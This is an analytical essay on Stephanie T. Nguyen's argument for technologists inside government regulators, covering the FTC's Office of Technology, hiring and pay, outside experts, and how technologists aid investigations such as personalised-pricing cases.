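# Stephanie T. Nguyen's case for technologists inside government regulators

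## Nguyen and the argument for technical staff inside the FTC

Stephanie T. Nguyen is an interface designer and researcher who served from 2021 to 2025 as chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. In February 2023 she became the first head of its Office of Technology, a unit of engineers, data scientists and designers who work on the agency's cases and policy rather than its internal IT. She argues that a regulator of AI and data businesses needs people on staff who can read code, analyse data and recognise how a screen's design influences what users do.

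Nguyen trained in design and public policy. Her FTC biography lists her specialism as human-computer interaction and user experience research, the study of how people use products. At the US Digital Service, a White House unit that put technologists to work on public services, she helped build systems for visa processing, Medicaid and Medicare enrolment and student loans, according to Center for Law and the Economy's *Stephanie Nguyen*, her profile at Columbia University. She also led research at the MIT Media Lab and Consumer Reports into food delivery fees, car insurance prices that varied with a driver's education and occupation, and the data practices of mental health apps. This work resembled an FTC investigator's, but she had no power to make companies answer. In *The Great Doing*, a keynote to a computing conference in Rio de Janeiro, Nguyen (2024) traced her distrust of privacy notices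 and consent pop-ups to her years of designing them.

Nguyen became the FTC's acting chief technologist in October 2021, under chair Lina Khan, and chief technologist a year later. In February 2025, Jody Godoy of Reuters reported that Jake Denton, a former technology policy researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, was replacing her. Nguyen then held partly overlapping fellowships at Georgetown's Institute for Technology Law & Policy and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, according to Tech Policy Press' *Stephanie T. Nguyen*. She is now a senior fellow at Columbia, where she helps state and local enforcers build the kind of capacity she built in Washington.

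### What the FTC does and how it gets information

The FTC protects consumers from "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and enforces antitrust law against "unfair methods of competition". The FTC (2025) defines a practice as deceptive if it involves a material claim, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In the Rio keynote, Nguyen described the mission as making sure people and businesses do not get "tricked, bullied, or coerced in the marketplace." The FTC's authority covers the whole economy, with some exceptions such as banks and common carriers. The agency had 1,014 employees on 31 March 2026, according to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

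The FTC can compel companies to hand over information for its investigations. A subpoena obtains existing documents and testimony. A civil investigative demand can also require the company to write reports and answer questions. The agency's consumer protection bureau may use only civil investigative demands when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices, while the competition bureau may use either. A company can petition the Commission to narrow or quash a demand, and the Commission can ask a federal court to enforce it.

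Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the Commission order companies to answer questions about their business and practices without suspecting them of wrongdoing. It can use these orders for studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, and it can later publish parts of what it learns. A company that still refuses to answer thirty days after a notice of default faces a penalty for each further day. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers.

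Both instruments have a limitation that is important to Nguyen's case. A company only has to answer the questions the agency asks, so someone at the agency has to know what to ask.

### The argument

Nguyen made her case in the weeks around the office's launch, in a founding blog post and in interviews with a magazine and a radio programme. She was recruiting at the time (the post ends with a link to the job listings), so all of this is partly an advertisement for an office she led. There is an argument in it all the same, and it runs roughly like this:

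1. Nearly every company now has a technical component.
2. Technology changes too fast, and in too many places at once, for the agency to go looking for an expert each time a case needs one.
3. The facts that decide a case often lie in code, data and design.
4. The agency therefore needs permanent staff who can find those facts and read them.

The claim about companies is the easiest to accept. In Marketplace's *How the FTC’s new technology office will regulate Big Tech* (2023), Nguyen said the line between tech and non-tech companies was "becoming less relevant", and she named health care and transportation as industries that technology had already entered. The range has since widened. In *A view from DC*, an October 2026 column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan described consumer protection liability as covering what a company's autonomous AI agents do. But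 this alone does little to show that regulators need technical staff. A case against a gym for posting a false price on its website involves technology, but any lawyer can read the page without a technologist's help.

Nguyen argued that technology was changing too quickly for the FTC to rely only on finding a specialist for each matter. The founding post, the FTC's *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, has her fuller wording: "we can't rely solely on a case-by-case approach to engaging experts." "Solely" leaves room for outside specialists, but she also wanted a team "nimble enough, general enough" to learn about things nobody had yet seen coming. In Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* (2023), she said that the pace and volume of change "means that we can't rely on a case-by-case approach", which, without the mention of experts, can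 sound like a complaint about enforcing the law one company at a time. She offered no count of cases that had stalled because the agency lacked an engineer, so this part of the argument rests on her judgment as an insider.

Nguyen's argument depends mostly on the claim about where the facts are, which she illustrated more than she stated. On Marketplace, she gave the example of a company that sets prices by algorithm. The agency has to ask how the company built the model and what "inputs and variables and parameters" go into it, and then someone has to interpret the answer. She also mentioned firms that track keystrokes and mouse movements, or run A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a page to users at random and keeps the one that performs better. In 2022 the FTC settled with the credit-score company Credit Karma for $3 million over claims that it had used deceptive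 design and A/B testing to lead people to apply for credit cards that many of them could not get.

Cases like that one make the claim convincing. A test of this kind can leave a record of which wordings the company compared and what it learned about each. That record bears directly on whether a page was likely to mislead a reasonable person. The legal test for unfairness can also depend on technical evidence, since whether consumers could have avoided an injury may depend on what the software collected without showing them. Legal education does little to prepare anyone for these questions of fact. Nguyen did not say how many of the FTC's cases look like this, as opposed to the gym with the false price.

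### The office and its predecessors

In her June 2024 keynote in Rio, Nguyen described three functions of the Office of Technology, which had a staff of about a dozen. The office supports the agency's investigations and cases, advises FTC staff and the Commission on policy and research, and engages outside experts and other interested parties to advance the enforcement work. The FTC (2023) had described the third function more loosely when it announced the office, saying it would "highlight market trends and emerging technologies" through workshops and conferences. By 2024 Nguyen had tied even the conferences to enforcement.

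Nguyen told Marketplace that "hiring technologists in government is not a new development" and pointed to the US Digital Service. In the founding post, she gave an example from the 1930s, when radio brought advertisements into American homes, including one for a heating pad whose magnetic field supposedly cured rheumatism. The FTC set up a Special Board of Investigation to review radio transcripts in bulk. When complaints came in, staff requested the advertising copy and samples of the product, and consulted the Food and Drug Administration and the Public Health Service on the science.

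The FTC appointed its first chief technologist, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, during the Obama administration. In 2015 it turned a small Mobile Technology Unit into an Office of Technology Research and Investigation, which gave investigators and attorneys technical help, training and research. That office was part of the consumer protection bureau and served its mission, while the competition bureau had its own Technology Enforcement Division. Nguyen credited both units and added a central team that either bureau could call on, with casework as its first priority.

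The post of chief technologist depended heavily on who was running the agency. Acting chair Maureen Ohlhausen named one of her own attorney advisers, Neil Chilson, acting chief technologist, according to the Benton Institute's *Acting FTC Chairman Ohlhausen Appoints Neil Chilson as Acting Chief Technologist*. The post was vacant in January 2020, according to the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2020). Khan then brought in advisers from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry (ExecutiveGov, 2021). This history supports Nguyen's case better than her own point that many agencies at home and abroad were also hiring technologists, which shows only that the idea was popular. An office with its own staff and procedures has a better chance of lasting than an adviser's influence, which can end when the chair who appointed them leaves.

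### Staff or outside experts

Instead of keeping a standing team, an agency can hire a specialist when a case calls for one, and Felten's career suggests that this can work. When the FTC hired him, the digital rights group EFF noted that he had been the Justice Department's lead computer science witness in its antitrust case against Microsoft. He was already a part-time consultant to the FTC by then. The investigators who asked the Public Health Service about heating pads in the 1930s also relied on outside expertise. These examples raise the question of why the FTC should employ engineers all year round.

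Employing experts in-house could also save the FTC money, although Nguyen did not press this argument. A 2019 audit found that the agency paid expert witnesses more than $750 an hour on average, according to MLex's *US FTC expert witness costs consistently higher than anticipated*, and in December 2020 its chief operating officer warned staff that the strain on its funds might mean fewer cases. The agency's internal watchdog, the FTC Office of Inspector General (2026), reported that over five years the agency had made more use of in-house experts and had begun to require case teams to justify hiring outside ones. This evidence supports in-house expertise in general more than it supports in-house engineers. MLex (2026) reported that, under its latest strategic plan, the FTC aims to save money by training its own economists to serve as experts in litigation, but nobody seems to have published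 comparable cost figures for technologists.

Unpaid experts bring their own difficulties. The FTC Office of Inspector General examined the agency's use of them in its *Audit of the FTC’s Unpaid Consultant and Expert Program* (2022). *Beware of Unpaid Consultants In Federal Agencies* (2023), a RealClearMarkets opinion piece, quotes the finding that the programme "lacks a comprehensive system of controls", along with a warning about legal and security risks.

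Nguyen's argument for permanent staff is stronger on timing. An expert witness usually answers a question that lawyers have already framed. If nobody on the team knows that a pricing model keeps a log of its inputs, nobody demands the log, and the company has no duty to volunteer it. A consultant could help draft the demand, but only if someone had already noticed that the case needed technical help, and the agency would lose much of what the consultant learned when the contract ended. Permanent staff can carry a method from one case to the next, which is what Nguyen meant when she told Marketplace that she wanted "scalable methods and processes".

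Her reasons for hiring in-house technologists do not extend to expert testimony at trial. The FTC will still need witnesses with long records in a narrow field and some independence from the agency. A dozen people also cannot be deep specialists in everything from advertising technology to virtual reality. Her argument therefore supports only a permanent core staff who know when to seek outside help and can judge what they get.

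Tejas Narechania, faculty director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology, gave Popular Science a different reason. He said critics had sometimes faulted the FTC for not fully understanding the industries it oversees, and that with its own experts the agency could stop "relying on the very entities it's supposed to be scrutinizing" for information. Narechania had no office to staff, so his support is a useful addition to Nguyen's. But his point is somewhat overstated, because a technologist at the FTC still works largely from what the company hands over. The agency gains the ability to tell when an answer is incomplete or makes no sense. An academic on contract who did not also consult for the industry could offer much the same independence. Narechania's reason therefore favours getting expertise from outside the company, but the argument about timing is needed to justify hiring those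 experts as staff.

An FTC that is independent of companies can still depend on the White House. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire FTC commissioners, as Mike Masnick recounts on Techdirt's *alvaro bedoya* page. Technologists can tell the Commission what a system does, but the commissioners decide which systems to look into.

The office has not divided the parties much so far. The four sitting commissioners, including the Republican Christine Wilson, voted unanimously to create it. The Washington Times (2023) described it as a vehicle for "aggressive reviews of the tech sector" and reported it alongside the resignation of Wilson, the last Republican commissioner, who accused Khan's FTC of "continuing lawlessness", but her complaint in that report concerned the agency's challenge to a Meta acquisition. Under a Republican chair, Andrew Ferguson,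 the FTC still lists the Office of Technology among its offices, with Ian Mason as acting chief technology officer, and its page for the office describes nearly the same three functions that Nguyen gave in Rio.

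## Hiring technologists and bringing in temporary experts

In February 2023, Nguyen planned to hire about 12 people for the new office, which would roughly double the number of technologists at the FTC, according to Popular Science. The FTC reported the equivalent of 1,217 full-time staff that year, so the new hires would make up about 1% of the agency. Nguyen wanted security and software engineers, data scientists, AI experts, interface designers and researchers, and people who knew advertising technology or virtual reality, so most of these fields would get one person at most.

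A team that thin needs people who are useful outside their own specialism, and Nguyen told Marketplace that she was looking for more than technical expertise. She wanted people who could explain complex information to colleagues without their training, find the key facts in "a bunch of dense documentation", understand how harms reach people in everyday life, and have a sense of business incentives. Her example of deceptive design was a gym membership that a customer can buy in ten seconds but cancel only by printing a form and posting it to a warehouse. Besides describing that process, the team has to ask what the company earns from customers who give up halfway.

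Explaining technology to lawyers takes some practice. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who has twice served as a chief technologist at the Justice Department, discussed this in *How Technologists Can Help Regulators with Erie Meyer and Laura Edelson* (2025), a podcast by Sherman, Meyer and colleagues. Her academic colleagues interrupt as soon as they stop following, but lawyers often let her carry on, so she learned to pause and ask them what they had heard her say.

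In her 2024 Rio keynote, Nguyen picked out four of her dozen or so staff:

- a software engineer and journalist who had built an iPhone version of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity
- an investigative data journalist who had covered algorithmic discrimination and gig work
- a mathematician who had specialised in debunking the digital advertising business
- a civic technologist who had simplified income checks for food stamps

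Two of the four had been journalists, which fits her criteria, since reporters find facts in documents and explain them to strangers. It is unclear whether she reached the number she wanted. If twelve hires doubled the number of technologists at the FTC, the total would have been about 24. She may have been counting only her own office in Rio, not technologists elsewhere in the agency, or she may not have filled every post.

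### Borrowing experts

After leaving the FTC, Nguyen wrote a guide for state agencies with Edelson and two other former federal technologists, Jonathan Mayer of the Justice Department and Erie Meyer of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates financial products. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Working with Technologists*, suggested free or cheap ways for an agency with no technologists to get help "while you build your team". They named several arrangements without defining them, but in general terms these work as follows:

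- Under a detail, one government office lends an employee to another for a fixed period.
- A mobility agreement does much the same across a wider boundary, for instance between a university and an agency.
- In a talent exchange, organisations send staff to work in each other's offices.
- A gift of services is work that someone does for the agency without charging it.
- A consulting agreement pays an outsider for a defined piece of work.

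The rules differ between states and agencies, so Nguyen and colleagues tell readers to ask their human resources department what it allows. They also suggest approaching the state's digital service team, if it has one, and academics, some of whom may be willing to include an agency's questions in their research. Their list doesn't include fellowships, although a fellow could probably join an agency under several of these arrangements.

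They also suggest using U.S. Digital Response, a nonpartisan group that helps governments for free. Their sample project for the group is to study how scammers target older people on large platforms and build a prototype for monitoring the trend. This work suits temporary experts because it has a natural end and does not require access to confidential files from a live case.

Temporary experts can start work that continues after they leave. At the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, Edelson found that staff lacked the systems to handle the volume of data in their cases, including agricultural cases. In 2023 she began a plan to modernise those systems, which Meyer described as a $44 million programme. Edelson then returned to academia for a year before joining the department's Civil Rights Division. By October 2025 she thought the Antitrust Division was perhaps halfway through the plan.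 Continuing the work without her depended on the division having its own staff and money.

Meyer, Nguyen's predecessor as the FTC's chief technologist, also stayed only briefly in 2021. The agency was advertising for technologists, engineers and content strategists to work alongside its attorneys, but she soon left for the CFPB, according to Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants*. The FTC lost the person promoting its hiring plans, but Nguyen, her deputy, already knew the agency and took over. An agency that relies on one borrowed expert would have no deputy to do this.

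Conflicts of interest are harder to manage. A consultant may have other clients, an engineer on loan may return to an employer that competes with the company under investigation, and an academic may depend on a platform for data or funding. Nguyen and her co-authors give no advice on handling these conflicts or on which case files a temporary expert should see. This is a gap in the guide, particularly since the FTC's inspector general had already found weak controls in the agency's programme for unpaid consultants.

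Permanent staff have conflicts of interest too. State regulators have been recruiting from large technology companies and hiring former chief privacy officers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States’ Tech Hiring Push* (2025). People also go from regulators to industry. Meyer recalled companies hiring a former FTC chair to sit across the table from her team and explain that the records it wanted did not exist.

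Financial disclosure helps somewhat. Jake Denton, who succeeded Nguyen, had to file a form listing his outside positions, employment-related assets and sources of pay, according to ProPublica's *Jake J. Denton*. But once disclosure reveals a conflict, the agency still has to keep the person off the case, which is difficult if nobody else there understands the technology.

### Technologists in leadership

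The guide comes with a template that agencies can adapt, Georgetown Law's *Working with Technologists at [Insert Agency / Organization]* (2025). It recommends giving technologists a place in agency leadership, "not just as advisors, but as leaders", in posts such as chief technologist. One reason is that technologists find it much harder to help when a team brings them in late, and a senior one can hear about a case while the agency is still deciding whether to pursue it. The other is that leaders can build the team by mentoring colleagues and influencing whom the agency hires, and can warn about risks that have not yet produced a case.

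Edelson's modernisation plan supports this. The Justice Department recruited her with policy questions in mind, and nobody asked her to check whether its systems could cope. She was able to check because her job let her talk to case teams across the division, while a consultant on a single case would have had little reason to look.

The FTC's own history is less encouraging. Denton graduated from university in 2021 and was an intern in Congress and a fellow at the Federalist Society before joining the Heritage Foundation, Godoy reported. He had called for AI legislation and for a bigger American role in setting international AI standards. Nguyen also trained partly in policy, so the roles of technologist and policy specialist overlap, but Godoy's account of Denton's career includes no work building or testing technology. A chair can also leave the post empty. The FTC's website still showed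 the January 2020 vacancy that December.

A leadership seat therefore brings technical knowledge into an agency's decisions only if the person holding it has that knowledge. The recommendation also suits large agencies better than small ones. In many states, Meyer said, one person leads all the consumer protection and privacy work. A chief technologist there would have nobody to lead, and the office would probably gain more from an engineer who worked on cases full time.

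### Whether the mission makes up for the pay

Marketplace's interviewer asked Nguyen about the common criticism that government struggles to compete with private employers for talent. She answered by listing problems recruits could work on, and did not mention salaries. They could test whether an AI product was "snake oil", or find out whether automated systems for evaluating teachers were affecting their pay and tenure. She thought leading with the mission, and then actually doing the work, would be "a pretty strong way to recruit".

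The best evidence for this view comes from Meyer, who told Sherman and colleagues that whenever she advertised a technologist's job protecting consumers or helping small businesses, she got "like a thousand job applicants". Edelson added that many technologists are not trying to earn as much as they can. She left a career in industry because it made her sad and went into academia, which does not pay especially well either.

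A thousand applicants is a lot, even if the figure is a rough recollection, but it doesn't show how many were good candidates or how many turned the job down. Some of Meyer's vacancies were presumably at the CFPB, which can pay more than the FTC. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, the FTC complains that the law bars it from using the pay scale of the CFPB or the Securities and Exchange Commission. It blames pay for its 2024 staff satisfaction score of 69%, one point below the average for medium-sized agencies.

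One point is not much, and the score covers all staff, not just technologists. In the same document, satisfaction falls from 89% in 2020 to 60% in 2021. Pay is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop, so other aspects of working at the agency probably mattered far more. Slow hiring may also be a problem. In 2024 the FTC took an average of 48 days after a vacancy closed to make a tentative offer, down from 65 days two years earlier. A good engineer could easily have accepted another job while waiting.

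The four hires Nguyen described in Rio had backgrounds in journalism, open-source software, civic technology and research on advertising. Most had already chosen interesting or useful work over the highest salary, so her reply to the pay objection looks right for them. It is much weaker for someone who trains large AI models at a leading company, and none of the four had that experience when she hired them.

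A shortage of posts seems to be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of applicants. When Sherman raised the pay gap, Meyer said that the biggest challenge was the deliberate underfunding of state enforcers. The mission also attracts people only while the agency is pursuing it, and few would take a pay cut otherwise. At the CFPB, the Trump administration had fired and reinstated the technologists several times by October 2025. They still had jobs, but Meyer understood from court records that the bureau was not letting them do work such as supervising large technology companies that offer financial services.

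### Staffing since 2025

Nguyen's team remained at the FTC after she left. In October 2025 Meyer said that the agency still had a chief technologist and some technologists hired under President Biden. Denton led the office for about ten months at most, since Ian Mason had replaced him on the FTC's organisation chart by 5 December 2025. The chart marked Mason and six other office heads as acting, which suggests that the agency was not neglecting technology in particular.

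The current size of the FTC's Office of Technology is hard to establish. The agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, published in April 2026, lists it among the offices that support the FTC's bureaus, but the staffing tables don't list it separately. Other signs are mildly discouraging. Chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex in June 2026 that he needed a larger budget partly to hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals, and MLex's report does not mention technologists. The FTC's Senate testimony (2026) named four components that carry out the agency's work. They included the Office of Policy Planning, which the budget document puts in the same supporting group as the Office of Technology, but not the Office of Technology itself.

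The FTC's headcount in March 2026 was roughly a fifth below the 1,292 full-time equivalents it used in 2024, although headcount and full-time equivalents are not quite the same measure. Surviving that decline is an achievement for a new office of about a dozen people, though outsiders can't easily tell how many of them are left.

The growth in hiring technologists has moved to the states. In June 2025 Bloomberg Government found at least six states, led by both parties, bringing in technologists to help enforce privacy law: California, Texas, Oregon, Connecticut, Minnesota and Delaware. Oregon said it had modelled its approach on the FTC and the CFPB after seeing firsthand how they benefited from in-house technical staff. This is the clearest evidence that Nguyen's office influenced anyone else, although it comes from one state. The states also had their own reasons to hire, because new privacy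 laws were about to take effect and the future of federal enforcement was uncertain.

Meyer gave a higher figure that October. She believed that "20, maybe" of the state attorneys general, the chief legal officers who enforce their states' consumer protection laws, had some technical staff. But she also counted investigators who happened to have a technical background, so the number had not necessarily more than tripled since June. Nobody seems to have published a firmer count for 2026.

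Money is likely to limit how many technologists states hire. Some states had set aside funds for them, but others were drawing on budgets already stretched by other enforcement work, and lawsuits with the Trump administration were adding to the strain in Democratic states. Sharing staff might help states that cannot afford their own engineers. Bloomberg Government reported that seven attorneys general and California's privacy agency agreed in April 2025 to pool resources and staff for coordinated enforcement.

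Many attorneys general are taking on AI companies without waiting for technical staff. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Liability* (2026), Meyer praised a letter in which 42 of them had asked for changes to AI platforms and for data about how they worked. If her estimate of 20 still held, at least 22 of those who signed had no technologist in the office. She said that attorneys general "don't even need somebody like me" to ask some of the fundamental questions, such as what executives knew about a danger and whether they hid it, as in the case against the tobacco company Philip Morris. Lawyers have plenty of practice with such questions, but they would have more trouble judging whether the data they received was complete.

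## What technologists do in an investigation

Nguyen wants technologists to work on a case with the lawyers from the start, rather than wait for the lawyers to send them technical questions. In the template that Georgetown Law published with the 2025 guide, she and her co-authors advise agencies to put technologists on the core case team and bring them to its regular meetings. They also want lawyers to share their working theories of harm, their current ideas about whom the company hurt and how, with the technologists.

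An engineer notices different things when they know the theory of the case. Suppose a lawyer sends over a database and asks what one column contains. The engineer replies that it estimates how likely each customer is to stop buying, which is correct but of little use. If the engineer knew that the team suspected the company of overcharging its most loyal customers, they would investigate that column first.

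A small office can't do this for every case. In 2023 Nguyen told Marketplace that she wanted "core triage points" with the FTC's consumer protection and competition bureaus, which suggests that her staff would join some cases and only advise on others. The template also describes lighter forms of help, such as a single call, a quick email about whether a company's technical claim is believable, or a memo. Nguyen and her co-authors don't explain how to decide which cases deserve a full team member, which is probably the hardest decision for an office of about a dozen people.

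### The five stages of a case

The template divides casework into five stages and lists tasks for technologists at each. In the discovery stage, the agency demands documents and data. A deposition is questioning under oath.

| Stage | What the technologist works from | What they do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-investigation | News reports, public technical documents, the product itself | Judge whether the suspected practice is technically plausible and in use | A memo for the lawyers and a list of the data and expertise the case would need |
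| Discovery | Draft demands and the company's objections to them | Make requests precise, negotiate over data, help to question engineers | Wording for subpoenas and civil investigative demands, questions for depositions |
| Investigation | Source code, database layouts, system diagrams, internal presentations | Work out how the system behaves, test it, look for gaps in what the company handed over | Answers to the disputed questions of fact |
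| Litigation | Court filings and expert reports | Check technical claims and look for contradictions | Technical passages in complaints, charts, material for cross-examination |
| Settlement | Proposed terms | Judge whether the terms would work and how the agency could check them | Specific commitments, a monitoring plan, prototypes of notices |

### An illustrative pricing case

Suppose an agency suspects an online grocer of using personal data to set each customer's price. The first questions are the ones Nguyen gave Marketplace: how did the company develop its pricing model, and what are its inputs, variables and parameters?

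Each of those three words asks for something different. Say the grocer gives every customer a score between 0 and 1 for how little they seem to care about price, and sets the price of a $10 item like this:

price = $10 × (1 + 0.12 × score)

Browsing history and past orders are inputs, the score is a variable and 0.12 is a parameter. A customer who scores 0 pays $10 and one who scores 1 pays $11.20. If the agency asks only for the inputs, it learns that the grocer uses browsing history but not whether this raises prices by 12% or not at all. If it asks only for the variables, the grocer can answer "score" and leave out the personal data used to calculate it.

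Personalised pricing is not illegal in itself, so proving that prices varied would not be enough. Under the *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*, a draft published in August 2026, a business is likely to break the law if consumers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price and it doesn't tell them that their price depends on their data. The team therefore has to show that personal data affected the price and that the grocer failed to disclose this properly.

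In the pre-investigation stage, a technologist could ask several people to shop for the same basket at the same time and compare the prices. Consumer Reports and two other groups did this with the delivery company Instacart, according to *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026). They recruited 437 volunteers and analysed results from 193. About three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, some prices differed by as much as 23%, and basket totals varied by about 7% on average. But the groups could not establish that personal data caused the differences, and Instacart said it had assigned customers to prices at random.

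A test like this is a good reason to open a case but weak evidence for winning one, because only the company knows how it chose each customer's price. It can still have consequences. Instacart has stopped offering the technology that allowed such differences at Target and Costco, and Ferguson has said that an FTC investigation led the company to cancel its pricing experiment, according to WHIO-TV (2026).

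Without technologists, an agency may miss a case. Meyer told Sherman and colleagues that enforcement offices sometimes find cases only because someone on staff has a friend of a friend with the problem. She had her team pitch cases regularly, because technologists tend to look for patterns across a whole system.

The wording of a request matters most in discovery. If the agency demands documents about "personalised pricing", the grocer may reply that it has none, because its engineers call the project "offer optimisation", while a demand for everything about prices may produce a million emails. A technologist would ask for the pricing code, the model, the results of price experiments and a log of the price each customer saw. Meyer also suggests asking for a team's performance targets, which could show whether the grocer judged its pricing team by how much more money it got from each customer.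 Edelson said helping regulators find the right words for document requests was one of the things she did most regularly.

Companies may benefit from this precision too. An official at Oregon's justice department told Bloomberg Government that technical staff help enforcers check whether a request is feasible. A privacy officer at a firm that sells compliance software said pointed questions are easier to answer than ones that leave a company guessing what the regulator wants.

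The grocer might claim it no longer has the code it used last spring. When companies told Meyer they didn't have the records she wanted, her team would ask what they used for version control, the software that stores each change to a program. Edelson explained that engineers may save their code there several times a day, and companies can normally tell which version was running where and when. She called it "ludicrous" to suggest that this history might not exist.

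Nguyen was just as confident that companies keep system logs for months or years, but this seems less safe to assume. A record of every price shown to every customer takes a lot of storage, and many companies delete old logs on a schedule. An agency that needs the logs should tell the company early to preserve them.

The grocer might also offer a sample of its data. Meyer said that some law enforcement offices adopted the rule "sampling is for ice cream" once they had a technologist, and demanded all the data. A company that picks its own sample can leave out the customers who paid the most. Demanding everything prevents this, but a random sample that the agency draws itself would often show the same pattern with less data. The full data also includes the shopping records of many people unconnected to the case, and handling it requires systems that Edelson found the Antitrust Division lacked.

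Once the data arrives, the team can determine whether personal data affects the price, which the volunteers could not. The team runs the model the grocer used on a given day twice, with the same basket, shop and time, but changes one fact about the customer. If the price changes, that fact affects it. Some results need more careful interpretation. For example, a different postcode might raise the price only because delivery there costs more.

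If the grocer says it set prices at random, the team can check who received which price. Under random assignment, the customers who saw high prices should resemble those who saw low ones, apart from chance differences. If most of the high-price group rarely compare prices, the grocer's explanation is probably false. Lawyers without technical help would have to rely mostly on the company's own account of its system.

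In litigation, the technologist spends more time checking other people's claims. The grocer's lawyers can easily attack a complaint that misdescribes the pricing model, so someone who has read the code should review the complaint. If the grocer's expert testifies that prices followed demand, the technologist can find orders from the same shop in the same minute at different prices.

The size of a penalty can also depend on technical evidence. Meyer described a case, at an agency she did not name, in which the fine depended partly on how many people had seen a web page. The attorneys told her there was no way to know whether even the company had this number. She opened her browser's developer tools, which reveal the code behind a page, and showed them the company's analytics code. This is only one anecdote, but it is convincing because anyone can make the same check on an ordinary website.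 The agency would still have to demand the numbers from the company.

At the settlement stage, the technologist looks for ways the company could obey the order and carry on as before. If the order only forbade the grocer to set prices with personal data, the grocer could charge everyone $11.20 and send a $1.20 coupon to the customers who would otherwise leave. Each customer would then pay the same amount as before. So the order has to cover discounts too, and it has to require the grocer to keep logs the agency can use to repeat its tests.

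Meyer gave an example of a remedy that would have been too narrow. After news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data, an attorney suggested to her that the problem would be solved if Facebook stopped tracking people on facebook.com. She opened the website of the attorney's small-town newspaper and pointed out a tracking pixel, a piece of code that sends data about a site's visitors to another company. That remedy would have left the pixels on other sites in place.

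### The FTC's surveillance pricing study

Nguyen led an inquiry into this kind of pricing, according to her profile at the Center for Law and the Economy. In July 2024 the FTC used its 6(b) powers to order eight companies to explain the pricing services they offered. According to AdExchanger, the orders went to Mastercard, Revionics, Bloomreach, JPMorgan Chase, TASK Software, PROS, Accenture and McKinsey, and the FTC accused none of them of wrongdoing. The Office of Technology worked on the study with the agency's economists and both of its enforcement bureaus, according to the FTC's blog. Nguyen later recommended a similar arrangement to the states.

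The FTC (2025) published early findings in January, after its staff had analysed documents from six of the eight companies. Some of the tools recommended prices, others sorted shoppers into groups, and others determined which products a shopper saw first. They could use a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and items left in an online basket. Several companies told the FTC that their tools increased clients' revenue by 2–5%, and several claimed that their tools increased profit margins by 1–4%.

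The six companies had at least 250 clients between them, but not all of those clients necessarily charged individuals different prices. Some of the tools set prices for whole groups of stores, and some clients sold only to other businesses. Because the agency has to protect companies' trade secrets, staff illustrated their findings with hypothetical cases, such as a shop that shows new parents its more expensive baby thermometers first. Some of the companies objected that their tools were not for setting individual prices, and staff had not finished studying how the tools affected what people paid.

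Khan went further in the FTC's press release, saying that retailers "frequently use" personal information to set tailored prices. Her staff had read documents from firms that sell or advise on pricing tools, and those documents are much better evidence of what the tools can do than of how retailers used them.

The commissioners had voted unanimously to begin the study, but they split 3–2 over releasing these findings. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, accused the Democratic majority of rushing out "research summaries" to get a press release out before President Trump took office. Staff had compared their paper to the drafts academics circulate and the test versions software companies release. Ferguson replied that the FTC, unlike academics and software companies, can force companies to hand over information, and that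 companies might cooperate less if they feared early and damaging publication.

That objection was reasonable if a full report was coming. But Ferguson became chair within days and closed the public comment period less than a week after it opened, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025). He later announced that he was ending the study and would not release the full findings, according to Smalley's *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (2026). The public would have learned almost nothing from six months of work if he had won the vote in January.

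In October 2026 Ferguson's FTC began a new study by sending orders to Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. It said it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the 2024 study because Khan had questioned middlemen. The criticism is fair about whom the agency asked. Technologists helped run the 2024 study, but it still left the main question open because the retailers had most of the answers. However, the agency had also demanded client lists and copies of contracts in 2024, which would have helped it choose retailers for a second round. "Nothing" is also too harsh, since knowing which tools exist and what data they use makes it easier to question the companies that buy them.

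The new orders ask for the "inputs, tools and procedures" behind prices and gig workers' pay, which is close to what Nguyen said she would ask in 2023. It is unclear how much her old office is involved. The FTC (2026) filed its announcement under the Bureau of Consumer Protection and the Office of Policy Planning, though technologists may be helping them. The companies have 45 days to respond, so the first answers should arrive around mid-December.

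### Evidence from other cases

By June 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency had concluded cases against the carmaker Honda and the clothing company Todd Snyder. Bloomberg Government described these cases as a shift from reviewing privacy policies and other online documents to more technical investigation. Michael Macko, the agency's deputy director of enforcement, said his staff had examined what companies were doing "behind the scenes", including how they had set up systems to handle privacy requests. He thought a team of attorneys and technologists was the best way to do this.

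The difference matters because a company can promise customers a choice in its privacy policy that its software doesn't carry out, and reading the policy won't reveal this. But Macko was describing his own agency's work, and he didn't identify anything a technologist found in either case that a lawyer would have missed. Meyer's stories are more useful here because she explained what the attorneys believed and what changed their minds. In Connecticut, the head of the attorney general's privacy section was still curious to see what technologists could add to settlements, and said only that her office was "getting there on a few cases".

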